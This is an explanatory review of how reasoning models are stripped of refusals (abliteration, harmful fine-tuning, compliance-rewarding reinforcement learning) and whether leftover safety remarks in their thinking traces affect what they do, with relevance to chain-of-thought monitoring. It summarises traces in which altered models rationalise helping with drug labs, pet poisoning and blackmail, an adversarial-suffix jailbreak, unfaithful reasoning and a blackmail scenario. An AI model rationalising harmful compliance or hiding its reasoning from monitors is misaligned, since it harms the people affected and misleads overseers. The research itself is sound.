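# Safety reasoning in the thinking traces of models whose refusals have been removed

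## How reasoning models learn to refuse and how refusals are removed

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called the thinking trace, before giving the user a final response. Developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can alter the model to comply with requests it used to refuse. Some of these refusal-removed models still write about harm, law or policy in the trace before complying.

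In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) removed refusals from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and asked it for help equipping an illegal drug laboratory. The model wrote in its trace that "we need to be careful about legalities", then answered in full. The unaltered model refused the same request.

Safety deliberation means the sentences in a trace where the model considers harm, legality, policy or the user's intent. A remark about legality, for example, may have made the answer more guarded or helped the model find an excuse for answering. It may also be left over from earlier training and affect neither whether the model complies nor what it writes. People who read traces to catch harmful behaviour, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring, need to know which of these happened to judge how much weight to give a warning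 in a trace. They can't tell by rereading the sentence. It helps to know how the model learned to write such sentences and how removing its refusals affected what it had learned.

### Where a refusal can form

A chat model without a thinking trace begins its reply with the first token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, so any decision to refuse has to happen at the boundary between prompt and reply. Earlier work that Yamaguchi and colleagues cite found that the safety training of such models is correspondingly shallow and mostly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens.

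A reasoning model puts the trace in between. With x for the prompt, t for the trace and y for the final response, the probability of a whole output is

P(t, y | x) = P(t | x) · P(y | x, t).

The model generates the trace and the response in the same way, one token at a time, with special markers separating them. A refusal can form in the step from prompt to trace, before the model has written a word, at any sentence of the trace, or in the step from the finished trace to the response. The second factor in the formula contains x as well as t because the model still has the user's prompt to work from when it writes its response. The trace can therefore influence the response, but nothing in the architecture forces the response to follow from it. This means the model can write a warning in its trace and then comply, even though that is odd as an argument.

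### Two origins of safety deliberation

Much of the research on this subject uses two kinds of open model, and they learned to write about safety by different routes.

DeepSeek-R1 is the source of the first kind. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first experiment, R1-Zero, in which reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers and the correct placement of reasoning between markers. R1 itself went through several further stages, the last of which included safety training. For this, DeepSeek built a safety reward model from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek assessed helpfulness on the final summary alone, but harmlessness on the reasoning as well. Training therefore put direct pressure on R1's traces to look harmless, but only briefly, because general instruction data and preference-based rewards were used only in the last 400 of that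 stage's 1,700 steps.

DeepSeek then made distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate the written output of a larger one. It fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen on about 800,000 samples from R1. The distilled models learned from R1 only by predicting the next token in these samples. They had no reinforcement learning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues know of no documented safety training for them.

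A distilled model can therefore learn to write safety deliberation simply by imitating its teacher. If R1 tends to follow a dubious request with a sentence about the law, the student learns to produce one too. It should also learn the refusal that follows, insofar as the 800,000 samples contain such cases. But its training never rewarded it according to whether its own deliberation led to the right outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may produce "reasoning that has the form of deliberation without its full function", as one possible explanation for differences they saw between unaltered models. Size could also account for some of the contrast, since their distilled model had 8 billion parameters and the gpt-oss model they compared it with had 20 billion.

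The gpt-oss models belong to the second kind. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI taught them to refuse by deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety as a step towards refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe two stages. Supervised training first teaches the model to recall written safety policies and reason over them in the trace. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a judge model that takes safety into account. When the unaltered gpt-oss-20b refuses the drug-laboratory request, it names the relevant policy category in its trace, classes the request as disallowed and concludes that it must refuse.

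This appears to conflict with another statement in the model card, where OpenAI reports that it put no "direct optimization pressure" on the chain of thought of either model. That probably means that no reward graded the content of the trace during reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it worried that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. Supervised examples of reasoning over policy still shape the trace, and any reward for what comes after the trace also shapes it indirectly.

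Safety deliberation has different origins in distilled models and in gpt-oss, so removing refusals may affect it differently. In a distilled model, the deliberation may have had limited influence on the answer from the start, which would leave little for the removal to disrupt. In gpt-oss, it was at least trained for a purpose, so it is more natural to ask whether it still has some influence on the answer after refusals are removed. Both are starting guesses, since neither follows from the training recipe alone.

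### Three ways of removing refusals

Abliteration edits the model without training it. The idea goes back to Arditi and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that a single direction in the model's activations (the lists of numbers a model computes at each token) governs refusal in chat models without a trace. They found that removing this refusal direction disabled refusals at little cost to the model's other abilities. The direction is a difference of means. If μ₁ is the average activation on requests the model refuses and μ₂ the average on requests it answers, then

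r = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖,

where the division gives r unit length. Abliteration replaces an activation x by

x′ = x − r(r·x).

The product r·x measures how far x points along the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much, so r·x′ = 0. For example, if r is the first axis and x = (3, 2, 5), then x′ = (0, 2, 5), with only the refusal component removed.

Abliteration does not optimise the trace, since it gives the model no good traces to imitate and no reward for short or compliant ones. The edit still affects the trace, because the model generates it with altered activations. In the drug-laboratory case, the edited model's trace expressed a looser worry about the law instead of firmly reciting policy. But what the model learned to write about harm can remain to the extent that it doesn't depend on the deleted component, so leftover safety deliberation is fairly unsurprising.

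The method is also less precise on reasoning models than on the chat models for which Arditi and colleagues developed it. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they altered, though less reliably than in chat models, and that scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by a relative 5 to 30 per cent. A confused trace from an abliterated model may therefore just reflect damage caused by the method.

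Harmful fine-tuning covers the other two methods, both of which train the model further. In the supervised version, someone collects examples in which a harmful request receives a compliant answer, and trains the model to predict them token by token. The effect on the trace depends on what the examples contain:

- If they include traces that go straight to the task, training pushes safety deliberation down.
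- If they include traces that voice a concern and then comply, training teaches that very pattern, and a warning in the altered model's trace may be new material with no link to its original safety training.
- If they include only final responses, the trace has no target at all, and it changes only as a side effect of changes elsewhere in the model.

In none of these cases does the training check whether trace and response fit together. Each token counts separately.

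Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with safety training, on 1.2 million reasoning examples from mathematics, coding and science. The result, OpenThinker3-7B, gave harmful answers far more often than the original model.

The third method is reinforcement learning that rewards compliance. The model generates its own traces and responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Even if the grader sees only the final response, the update applies to the whole output. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used for R1 (for reasoning, not for removing refusals), shows how. For each prompt the model samples a group of outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, where these r's are plain scores and have nothing to do with the refusal direction. Each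 output then gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

and training raises or lowers the probability of output i, trace included, according to Aᵢ. Suppose 4 of 16 outputs comply and score 1, while 12 refuse and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each compliant output has an advantage of about +1.7 and each refusal about −0.6. Every sentence in the four compliant traces becomes more likely, including any sentence about legality that happened to be there.

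Under this kind of reward, a trace that warns and then complies earns the same as one that never mentions the law. The reward selects against any sentence that makes a refusal more likely. One would therefore expect safety deliberation that still leads to refusals to disappear during training, while deliberation that doesn't have this effect, or that argues for complying, can remain. Experiments that reward compliance test this expectation.

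Developers also make their own compliant models, usually called "helpful-only" models. OpenAI made internal versions of gpt-oss-120b using an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers complying with unsafe prompts, then added training in biology or cybersecurity. It did this to estimate how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make the model. OpenAI published its test results but did not release the altered models. The technique is close to the third method, but OpenAI used its own training system, which it describes as preserving the model's reasoning behaviour, whereas an outsider who alters a published model uses whatever tools and data are available. Traces from a helpful-only model are therefore weak evidence about what abliterated or amateur fine-tuned models write, and vice versa.

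### Compliance before any alteration

Several distilled models often comply with harmful requests even before their refusals are removed. A compliant trace from a distilled model after removal may therefore well not be caused by the removal.

Guha and colleagues tested five models that nobody had altered to remove refusals. On 400 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, they measured how often a grading model gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score. They also measured wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones. Each model refused only between 2.4 and 5.6 per cent of these.

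| Model | Maximally harmful answers, HarmBench (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat model) | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.5 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 36.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 42.8 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 55.5 |

The first row is a baseline for OpenThinker3-7B, which started from that chat model, so reasoning training alone raised the figure from 14.5 to 55.5 per cent. The DeepSeek model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the row is not a baseline for it. The measure counts only answers that got the top score, so the share of prompts with at least some compliance could be higher.

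Other tests of unaltered models gave broadly similar results. *HarmThoughts* (2026) is a collection of traces labelled sentence by sentence, whose sources include OpenThinker-7B and two distilled DeepSeek models. It notes that many of these models' answers comply with harmful requests without any weight editing or fine-tuning. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), a distilled model labelled OT-7B (apparently OpenThinker-7B) has a harmful rate above 40 per cent on one benchmark and nearly 30 per cent on another. Further fine-tuning with the paper's proposed method brought the rates of all the reasoning models tested close to zero, which hints that some of their original capacity to refuse was still present but inactive.

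gpt-oss-20b starts from a different place. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored the responses of unaltered models from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific compliance. The average was 0.23 for gpt-oss-20b, against 0.62 and 0.65 for the two distilled DeepSeek models. Their prompts included many borderline requests that a model might reasonably answer, so these averages overstate compliance with clearly harmful ones. The gap between the models is still large.

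A fair test of an alteration needs to run the same prompts before and after it, several times each, because a model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Yamaguchi and colleagues did something close to this in their main test of abliteration, which used held-out prompts that all four models refused before the edit. Without such a control, if an altered DeepSeek distilled model writes a warning in its trace and then complies, the original model might have done the same.

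## What would make the safety reasoning vestigial or causally active

Suppose a model whose refusals have been removed writes in its trace that a request may be illegal, then helps anyway. The remark about legality could have played any of four roles.

When a model reasons about safety and then complies, the safety reasoning may have had no effect, in which case the model would have given the same answer without it. It may have made refusal more likely, but not enough to prevent compliance in that run. It may have made compliance more likely by supplying a justification, for example when the model raises a concern and then supposes that the user is a researcher. Or it may have changed the answer without affecting how likely the model was to comply, by making the answer vaguer, giving it a fictional or academic framing, or adding a disclaimer.

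Safety deliberation is vestigial if it has no effect and causally active if it plays any of the other roles. Deleting a safety sentence, or replacing it with a neutral one such as a remark about formatting, should have a different result for each role.

| Role of the sentence | Compliance without it | Compliant answers without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | Same | Same |
| Makes refusal more likely | Rises | No prediction |
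| Justifies complying | Falls | No prediction |
| Shapes the answer | Same | Different detail, framing or disclaimers |

The safety reasoning in a single trace might play several roles. In the drug-laboratory example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, the abliterated gpt-oss-20b remarked on legalities, then supposed that the user might be a scientist and the laboratory a research facility. Its response described a "research-style" laboratory. The supposition looks like a justification, and it may also have set the framing of the answer, but we can't establish either from a single run.

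Justifications of this kind are often called motivated reasoning, because they argue toward a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, counted them in versions of gpt-oss-20b altered by reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. In versions that had first learned a written set of rules, 92 per cent of harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not apply. In versions without that earlier training the figure was 34 per cent, yet they ended up giving harmful answers about as often. Counting justifications therefore doesn't tell us whether they helped cause the harmful answers in the versions that wrote them almost every time.

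### The effect of a sentence

The effect of a safety sentence s on compliance is the difference between two rates:

effect(s) = P(comply | trace with s) − P(comply | trace with a neutral replacement).

A researcher estimates each rate by resampling, which means fixing part of the trace, generating the rest many times and counting the compliant responses. A negative effect means that the sentence makes refusal more likely, and a positive effect means that it works as a justification for complying. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) and *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) use similar signed differences on unaltered models, but they compare the trace just before a passage with the trace just after it.

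The definition uses a neutral replacement because deletion also shortens the trace and can leave a following "but" with nothing to contradict. The replacement also has to be something the model could plausibly have written. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the traces of unaltered models that were heading for blackmail in a fictional office scenario. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces had effects near zero, but sentences the model generated itself at that point had much larger effects. A small effect from an awkward edit is therefore weak evidence that the trace doesn't matter.

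The model can also regenerate removed content. If a researcher cuts a legal warning and the model writes it again two sentences later, the two rates will look alike because both sets of traces contain the warning. Macar and colleagues therefore compare only traces in which the content stays absent. Freezing the later sentences would also keep the warning out, but the original warning may have influenced those sentences. That part of its influence would then be present in both conditions and cancel out.

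### What the trace contains and what it could contain

People often confuse whether the safety sentences a model actually writes in its trace affect the outcome with whether the trace could affect the outcome if it contained different text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives an altered model the same harmful request 100 times under each of three conditions.

| Trace | Compliant runs out of 100 (invented) |
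| --- | --- |
| As the model writes it | 96 |
| Safety sentences deleted | 97 |
| Explicit refusal inserted | 55 |

If deletion is used in place of a neutral replacement, the existing sentences change compliance by 96 − 97 = −1 percentage point, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±5 points. The inserted refusal lowers compliance by 41 points, with a margin of about ±10. The existing sentences have almost no effect on compliance, but the trace can still change the outcome.

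Both experiments are needed, because someone who ran only the deletion might wrongly conclude that the model ignores its trace, and someone who ran only the insertion might wrongly conclude that its safety reasoning works. The 96 and 97 matter most for monitoring, because a monitor relies on the sentences the model actually writes. The 55 matters more to a developer who hopes to restore refusals by adding a reminder to the trace.

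Deleting all the safety sentences together can also hide effects that cancel out. If a warning lowers compliance by 10 percentage points and a later justification raises it by 10, removing both leaves the rate unchanged, even though both affect it. Researchers have to test them separately to detect these effects.

### What high compliance hides

The invented result is good evidence against the safety sentences strongly pushing the model towards refusal, because a strong push could have lowered the compliance rate a lot. It is much weaker evidence against the sentences making compliance more likely by justifying it. The model already complied in 97 of the 100 runs without them, so this effect could have raised the rate by at most 3 points.

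Suppose that a justification triples the odds of complying. On a borderline request where the model complies half the time, the odds rise from 1 to 3 and compliance rises from 50 to 75 per cent. On the request in the example, the odds rise from about 32 to 97, but compliance rises only from 97 to 99 per cent. Although the odds triple in both cases, with 100 runs per condition we would easily detect the 25-point gain and probably miss the 2-point gain.

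A 2-point effect on that request is small, so the justification was unnecessary there. But abliteration does not remove every refusal from reasoning models, and a justification could affect the outcome on requests that the altered model still sometimes refuses. Experiments therefore need borderline requests as well as ones the model nearly always answers. Macar and colleagues faced the same problem when they studied how the unaltered Qwen3-8B screens job applicants. They kept only prompts on which the model's decision varied, and it answered yes to these 46 per cent of the time on average.

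Ri and colleagues studied the points where the traces of four unaltered models switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and their results suggest that saturation is common. In 73 to 77 per cent of these switches, at least 95 per cent of the sampled responses already had the same outcome before the switch. Text that pushed further towards that outcome could hardly have shown an effect.

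Compliance rates also miss safety sentences that change what an answer says but not whether the model complies. A model could comply 96 times in 100 both with and without its safety sentences, yet give exact steps in one condition and only general information with a warning in the other. The compliance scores Yamaguchi and colleagues used capture part of this difference, since they also reflect how specific and convincing an answer is, but a researcher would need to grade disclaimers and framing separately. Comparing only compliant answers would also keep a change in the refusal rate from being mistaken for a change in detail.

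### Early decisions and whole-trace effects

Researchers can often predict from a model's hidden states whether it will refuse, before it has written any of its trace. The trace may still help cause the outcome, because the early states may predict the outcome by predicting what the trace will contain.

In unaltered models, Ri and colleagues could predict refusal well from the hidden state at the first token of the trace, yet the trace still influenced the outcome. Adding a short safety text at the start of the trace cut Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful prompts from 71 to 31 per cent. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 21 to 49 per cent, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. They caution that early readability "should not by itself" count as a failure, because some prompts are clear enough to settle at once. *Reasoning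 Theater* (2026) is consistent with this outside safety, finding that final answers were readable early on easier questions and only gradually on harder ones.

A classifier may be able to read an answer from a model's hidden states without the model having decided on it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained small classifiers on the hidden states of the unaltered Qwen3.5-4B just before it mentioned a wrong candidate while working through a puzzle. The classifiers identified that candidate 97 per cent of the time, but the model's eventual answer only 22 per cent of the time, close to chance. In Qwen3-8B, however, on multiple-choice knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to identify than the candidate about to be mentioned.

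The evidence is better for traces that follow a decision the model has already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) changed a model's hidden states to reverse its choice about using a tool, and the trace often rationalised the new choice. The rationalisation could still help keep that choice in place, and testing this would require changing the rationalisation itself.

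The opposite mistake is to credit the safety sentences when the evidence shows only that the trace as a whole matters. A trace also contains a restatement of the task, assumptions about the user and a plan for the answer, and any of these could produce the effect. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied an unaltered distilled DeepSeek model. They could reverse 39 per cent of refusals by changing activations while keeping the trace fixed, and 70 per cent when they also removed the trace. The trace evidently helped maintain the refusals, but removing all of it at once can't show which sentences did so.

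Yamaguchi and colleagues tested different opening sentences for the trace on the same unaltered model, and the results show how easily one could attribute the model's behavior to the wrong text. When the trace began with the model "trying to figure out how someone might" commit identity theft, the model almost always complied. When it began by noting that "someone is asking me how" to do it, the model refused in all 15 runs. Neither opening discusses harm or legality. Another opening did call the question "really concerning", and its average compliance score was 0.07, against 0.00 for the plain "someone is asking me" version. The expression of concern did not visibly increase refusal, but it could not have done so because the plain version already scored zero.

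Some kinds of sentence seem to affect outcomes more than others. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that planning and backtracking sentences had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or performed calculations. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found almost no effect from sentences about self-preservation and a larger one from sentences that planned the blackmail, so the stated motive apparently did not drive the behaviour. Safety sentences may often have little effect too, but some do influence the outcome. Between 71 and 92 per cent of the switches that Ri and colleagues studied had no significant effect on whether the model refused. Of those that did, 87 to 98 per cent moved the outcome in the direction their wording implied.

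### Faithfulness and the origin of "vestigial reasoning"

When a trace contains a warning and the model then complies, the mismatch is weak evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual definition, taken from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), under which reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's internal decision-making. The model may have recognised the harm and complied because something else counted for more or, in an altered model, because the alteration weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing. The warning would be accurate in both cases, and it might have lowered the chance of compliance in a run that complied anyway.

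Conversely, reasoning can be consistent with its answer and still be unfaithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with and without a hint and checked whether the trace mentioned using it. Traces often omitted the hint and contained other reasons for the answer.

Researchers studied this before reasoning models became common. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues truncated a model's reasoning, added errors to it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. Parcalabescu and Frank later objected that such edits test whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its reasoning reflects the underlying computation. The same objection applies to measuring the effect of a safety sentence, because text can influence an answer without explaining it truthfully.

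Macar and colleagues found a clear case of traces that were both unfaithful and causally active in an unaltered distilled DeepSeek model. They took traces in which the model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and placed the opening parts after the same questions with the hint removed. The more of the trace they carried over, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

Reasoning text can also be faithful but have no effect on the answer. Caleb Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about reinforcement learning and appears to be the source of the term "vestigial reasoning". Because rewards strengthen the whole output, text can persist after the model has learned to get the answer without it. Biddulph compares this to the vestigial organs that evolution leaves behind.

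Biddulph's main evidence is a test that Andy Arditi ran on a model trained to judge loan applications by a hidden rule, such as favouring one nationality. The model followed the rule 99.5 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. When Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it followed the rule 73.6 or 81.3 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. He seems to understate the reasoning's role a little, because if guessing would score about 50 per cent, the model lost between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing. The test also removed all the reasoning at once, so it can't separate useful sentences from useless ones.

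One commenter doubted that vestigial text would survive training that penalised length. Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably remove it, but worried that the model might learn to hide its reasoning in fewer words.

The biological comparison suits abliterated models like gpt-oss better than distilled ones, because the safety sentences in distilled models may never have had a function to lose. Biddulph also suggests that vestigial text, like a fossil, can be an informative but unreliable record of how the model once reasoned about a prompt. A warning that has no effect on the answer might therefore still indicate that the model recognised the request as harmful.

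## What the traces say after refusals are removed

Few traces from refusal-removed models are public, and most of them come from the experiment in which Yamaguchi and colleagues abliterated gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-8B and two distilled DeepSeek models. Some traces still contain concerns about whether the model should help. In others, the only concern is the danger to whoever carries out the plan, or the trace goes straight to planning.

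### How much refusal was left

The experiment measured compliance with StrongREJECT, a test in which a grading model reads the request and the final response but not the trace. The score is

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2,

where refusal is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. The main test used 24 prompts that all four models refused before the edit, with up to 25 responses to each. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried two versions of the refusal direction, one calculated from activations during the trace and one from activations at the end of the prompt.

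| Abliterated model | Mean score, direction from trace | Mean score, direction from end of prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Scores below 0.4 counted as refusals, and the unaltered models scored below that on all 24 prompts. The 0.29 in the first row is also below 0.4, so one version of the edit left that model refusing much of the time.

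The averages near 0.5 come from a mix of high and low scores, not from many half-hearted answers. Scores between 0 and 1 with mean m can't have a standard deviation above √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.50 for Qwen3-8B in the first column. Its actual standard deviation was 0.48, so nearly all of its scores must have been close to 0 or 1. The altered model usually either complied in full or gave nothing useful, and it did each about half the time. A test of safety sentences needs borderline prompts like these.

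The 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b has a different explanation. With that version of the direction, about 40 per cent of its traces never finished, and these counted as 0. The finished traces averaged about 0.93 (0.56 divided by 0.60). The edited model rarely refused, but it often broke down, sometimes into endless loops or gibberish.

On a broader set of 487 prompts, the edit based on the trace cut the refusal rate of gpt-oss-20b from 93.4 to 3.5 per cent and that of Qwen3-8B from 60.0 to 7.5 per cent. The two distilled DeepSeek models refused only 38.7 and 29.8 per cent of these prompts before the edit, and 0.4 and 3.9 per cent after it.

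### Six requests before and after the edit

Yamaguchi and colleagues printed five pairs of outputs, each showing one model's response to the same request before and after abliteration. An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), includes a sixth pair with both traces complete. In all six, the unaltered model recognized in its trace that the request was harmful, then refused.

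Two of the pairs come from gpt-oss-20b. In only a few sentences, the unaltered model called each request disallowed under policy and concluded that it must refuse. The published traces from after the edit contain no policy verdict. In the drug-laboratory example, the edited model made the remark about legalities and gave the innocent explanations described earlier. It then noted that the user's phrase "hard to trace", the best evidence against its innocent reading, might suggest a "clandestine vibe", but it still complied.

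The second gpt-oss request was for ways to poison neighbourhood pets. The altered model's trace included the possibility that this was a writing prompt, a reminder to avoid "actual instructions that could be used for harm", and the option of presenting the answer as fiction. The response opened with a note that the ideas were for a fictional setting, and the grader gave it 1.00. The score is no evidence that the reminder restrained the response. The fictional framing did carry over from the trace to the response, as we would expect if some of this deliberation shaped the answer without affecting compliance.

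Qwen3-8B reasoned at greater length when asked for a guide to blackmail. After the edit, it still wrote that blackmail is a crime in many places and that it had to be cautious. It then argued that an assistant's role is "to provide information, not necessarily to advise", and leaned towards giving the steps with disclaimers. This looks like motivated reasoning, although the model might have complied without the argument.

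The traces of the distilled DeepSeek models contained a different kind of concern. When asked about bombing an aircraft, the altered Llama version wrote that "the risk of getting caught is high, and the consequences are severe". When asked how to join a neo-Nazi organisation, the Qwen version mentioned serious legal and moral consequences and included a note to contact only people who seemed "legitimate and safe". A search for words about law or risk would find both passages, but they are mostly about the risks of carrying out the plan, and neither includes any reasoning about whether the model should be helping.

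In the sixth pair, the altered DeepSeek Llama model plans a speech to spread panic about vaccines. Its trace mentions that the claims might be false and the sources fake, but treats this as a problem of presentation. It discusses the audience's fear only as something to exploit. The complete trace contains no warning, and the closest it comes to an ethical objection is a line about sounding urgent "without being outright lies".

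The method may explain why this trace contains so little caution. In the earlier version, Yamaguchi and colleagues calculated the direction from traces that led to refusal and traces that led to compliance. They named it the "caution" direction because it was strongest where the unaltered model wrote about legal and ethical implications. Deleting it should suppress that kind of writing, so the warnings may be missing because of the direction they chose rather than because altered models generally omit them. Yang and colleagues also noted that ethical justifications were missing from traces when they steered a distilled model's activations.

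The same experiment gives some reason to think that the change in the trace matters. On 116 prompts, deleting the caution direction throughout raised the average score from 0.00 to 0.78, and deleting it only while the model wrote its trace raised the score to 0.69. In the second case, the model wrote its response without the deletion, after a trace that had lost much of its caution. However, it could also draw on the altered activations from the trace, so the words in the trace alone may not account for the result.

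The opening sentences also differ in the four pairs from the distilled DeepSeek models and Qwen3-8B, which also learned its reasoning from a larger model. In the unaltered traces, the model treats the request as a question from outside, with openings such as "the user is asking" or "I came across this question". The altered traces begin with "I need to figure out" or "I'm trying to figure out", as if the task were the model's own. In the test described earlier, openings much like these were enough to switch the unaltered DeepSeek Llama model between refusing and complying. Much of the edit's effect may therefore come from changing the first sentence, and a remark about legality two paragraphs later may come too late to change the outcome. The gpt-oss traces don't show this shift. Four pairs are limited evidence, but a larger set would be easy to check.

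### What the examples can establish

The six pairs show that an abliterated model can write about law or harm and then comply, and that it can also comply with almost no such deliberation. We can't infer how common either pattern is, because the researchers chose which examples to print. We also can't rank the models, because each pair uses a different request. Qwen3-8B learned largely by imitation, yet it deliberated at length, which counts against the idea that gpt-oss kept more of its safety deliberation because OpenAI trained it to reason about policy.

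Five of the six pairs are missing passages, so a warning that seems absent may just have been cut. Each trace is also a single attempt. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the 116 prompts in the earlier version because the unaltered DeepSeek Llama model had refused each of them once. When they ran the prompts five more times on the same unaltered model, about 17 per cent of the responses were harmful. A refusal before the edit and a compliant answer after it could therefore occasionally happen by chance.

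A model can produce this kind of trace without having its refusals removed. Yamaguchi and colleagues also attacked the unaltered DeepSeek Llama model by adding strings of apparent nonsense to its prompts. In one successful attack, on a request about sharing intimate images without consent, the model wrote of the ethics, "I'll set that aside for now". It ended its trace by noting that this was against the law and that it had to be careful, then answered.

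### Warnings in the final response

In hedged compliance, a response opens with a refusal or warning and then gives the requested content anyway. The abliterated Qwen3-8B did a version of this in the blackmail example, where its response began with a legal warning and labelled the guide hypothetical and not recommended, but still scored 0.99.

The score is high because the grading rules require the grader to ignore disclaimers except in creative writing. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe 0.50 as typical of a response that leads with caveats and offers limited useful content, and 0.75 as substantive compliance that may include superficial caution. A hedged response can score anywhere from the middle of the scale to the top, depending on what follows the hedge, so the averages in the table above don't measure how often the altered models added warnings.

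Hedging can also occur in unaltered models that are not reasoning models. *HarmThoughts* includes an example from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an unaltered chat model prompted to reason step by step about forging a passport. The output contained a disclaimer that the information was for educational purposes only and a mention of the penalties, followed by a description of materials and procedures.

When an altered model's trace and response both contain a warning, the first warning may have caused the second, or both may come from the same habit of attaching warnings to sensitive topics. Qwen3-8B wrote in its trace that the guide should perhaps include legal warnings, which makes the first explanation plausible in that case. Replacing that sentence with a neutral one would test whether it caused the warning in the response.

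### Helpful-only models

The safety behavior that remains differs across kinds of altered model. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger examined several models that are supposed to comply with every request: Jinx 32B (a version of Qwen3-32B), an abliterated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Most complied with almost all harmful requests, but the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused some, as did the helpful-only Opus 4.5 to a lesser extent.

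Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 also often expressed regret when the user asked about a harmful answer they had just given. Evidently they could still judge an answer to be inappropriate after giving it. The regret is weaker evidence of what they judged while answering, because the user's question may have prompted the judgement. Most of the models also continued to help with harmful requests when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told them to refuse.

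The abliterated Qwen model stopped refusing questions on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, but it often answered them with a strong slant in the party's favour. The slant survived the removal of refusals, and safety deliberation could too.

The study's most relevant observations about traces come from versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 that the researchers trained to comply with harmful requests and to follow a written "constitution" describing a helpful-only character. One version learned the constitution from questions and answers about it. On harmful requests, its traces often included remarks such as "no safety deliberation needed" or "no reason to refuse". These remarks almost disappeared in a second version, which was also trained on synthetic documents based on the constitution and generally went straight to the task.

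Both versions complied with harmful requests at high rates, so compliance rate doesn't predict whether a model will discuss safety in its trace. The first version's remarks are unlikely to be left over from its original safety training, because they mention refusing only to dismiss it and they fit the constitution the researchers had just taught the model. The grading model didn't see the reasoning during reinforcement learning, so it can't have rewarded the remarks directly. A program that searched traces for words like "safety" and "refuse" would still count the remarks as safety deliberation.

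### Counting safety sentences

The most detailed count available of what traces contain comes from unaltered models. *HarmThoughts* covers 1,018 traces from four models: OpenThinker-7B, QwQ-32B, and two distilled DeepSeek models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. It includes only traces that an earlier dataset had marked as harmful or partly harmful. People labelled 691 sentences to set the standard, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gave each of the 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels.

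| Group | Labels, with share of all sentences (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Disabling safety | Refusal suppression 0.5; constraint reframing 1.2; performative safety 1.2 |
| Enabling compliance | Intent rationalisation 1.4; persona adoption 0.7 |
| Executing harm | Task decomposition 14.3; domain knowledge 39.2; harmful verification 2.8; challenge engineering 4.3 |
| Concealing harm | Obfuscation 3.5 |
| Safety-preserving | Risk acknowledgement 5.1; safe alternative 2.5; compliance check 0.9 |
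| Neutral | Intent assessment 13.8; filler 7.5; ethical deliberation 1.3 |

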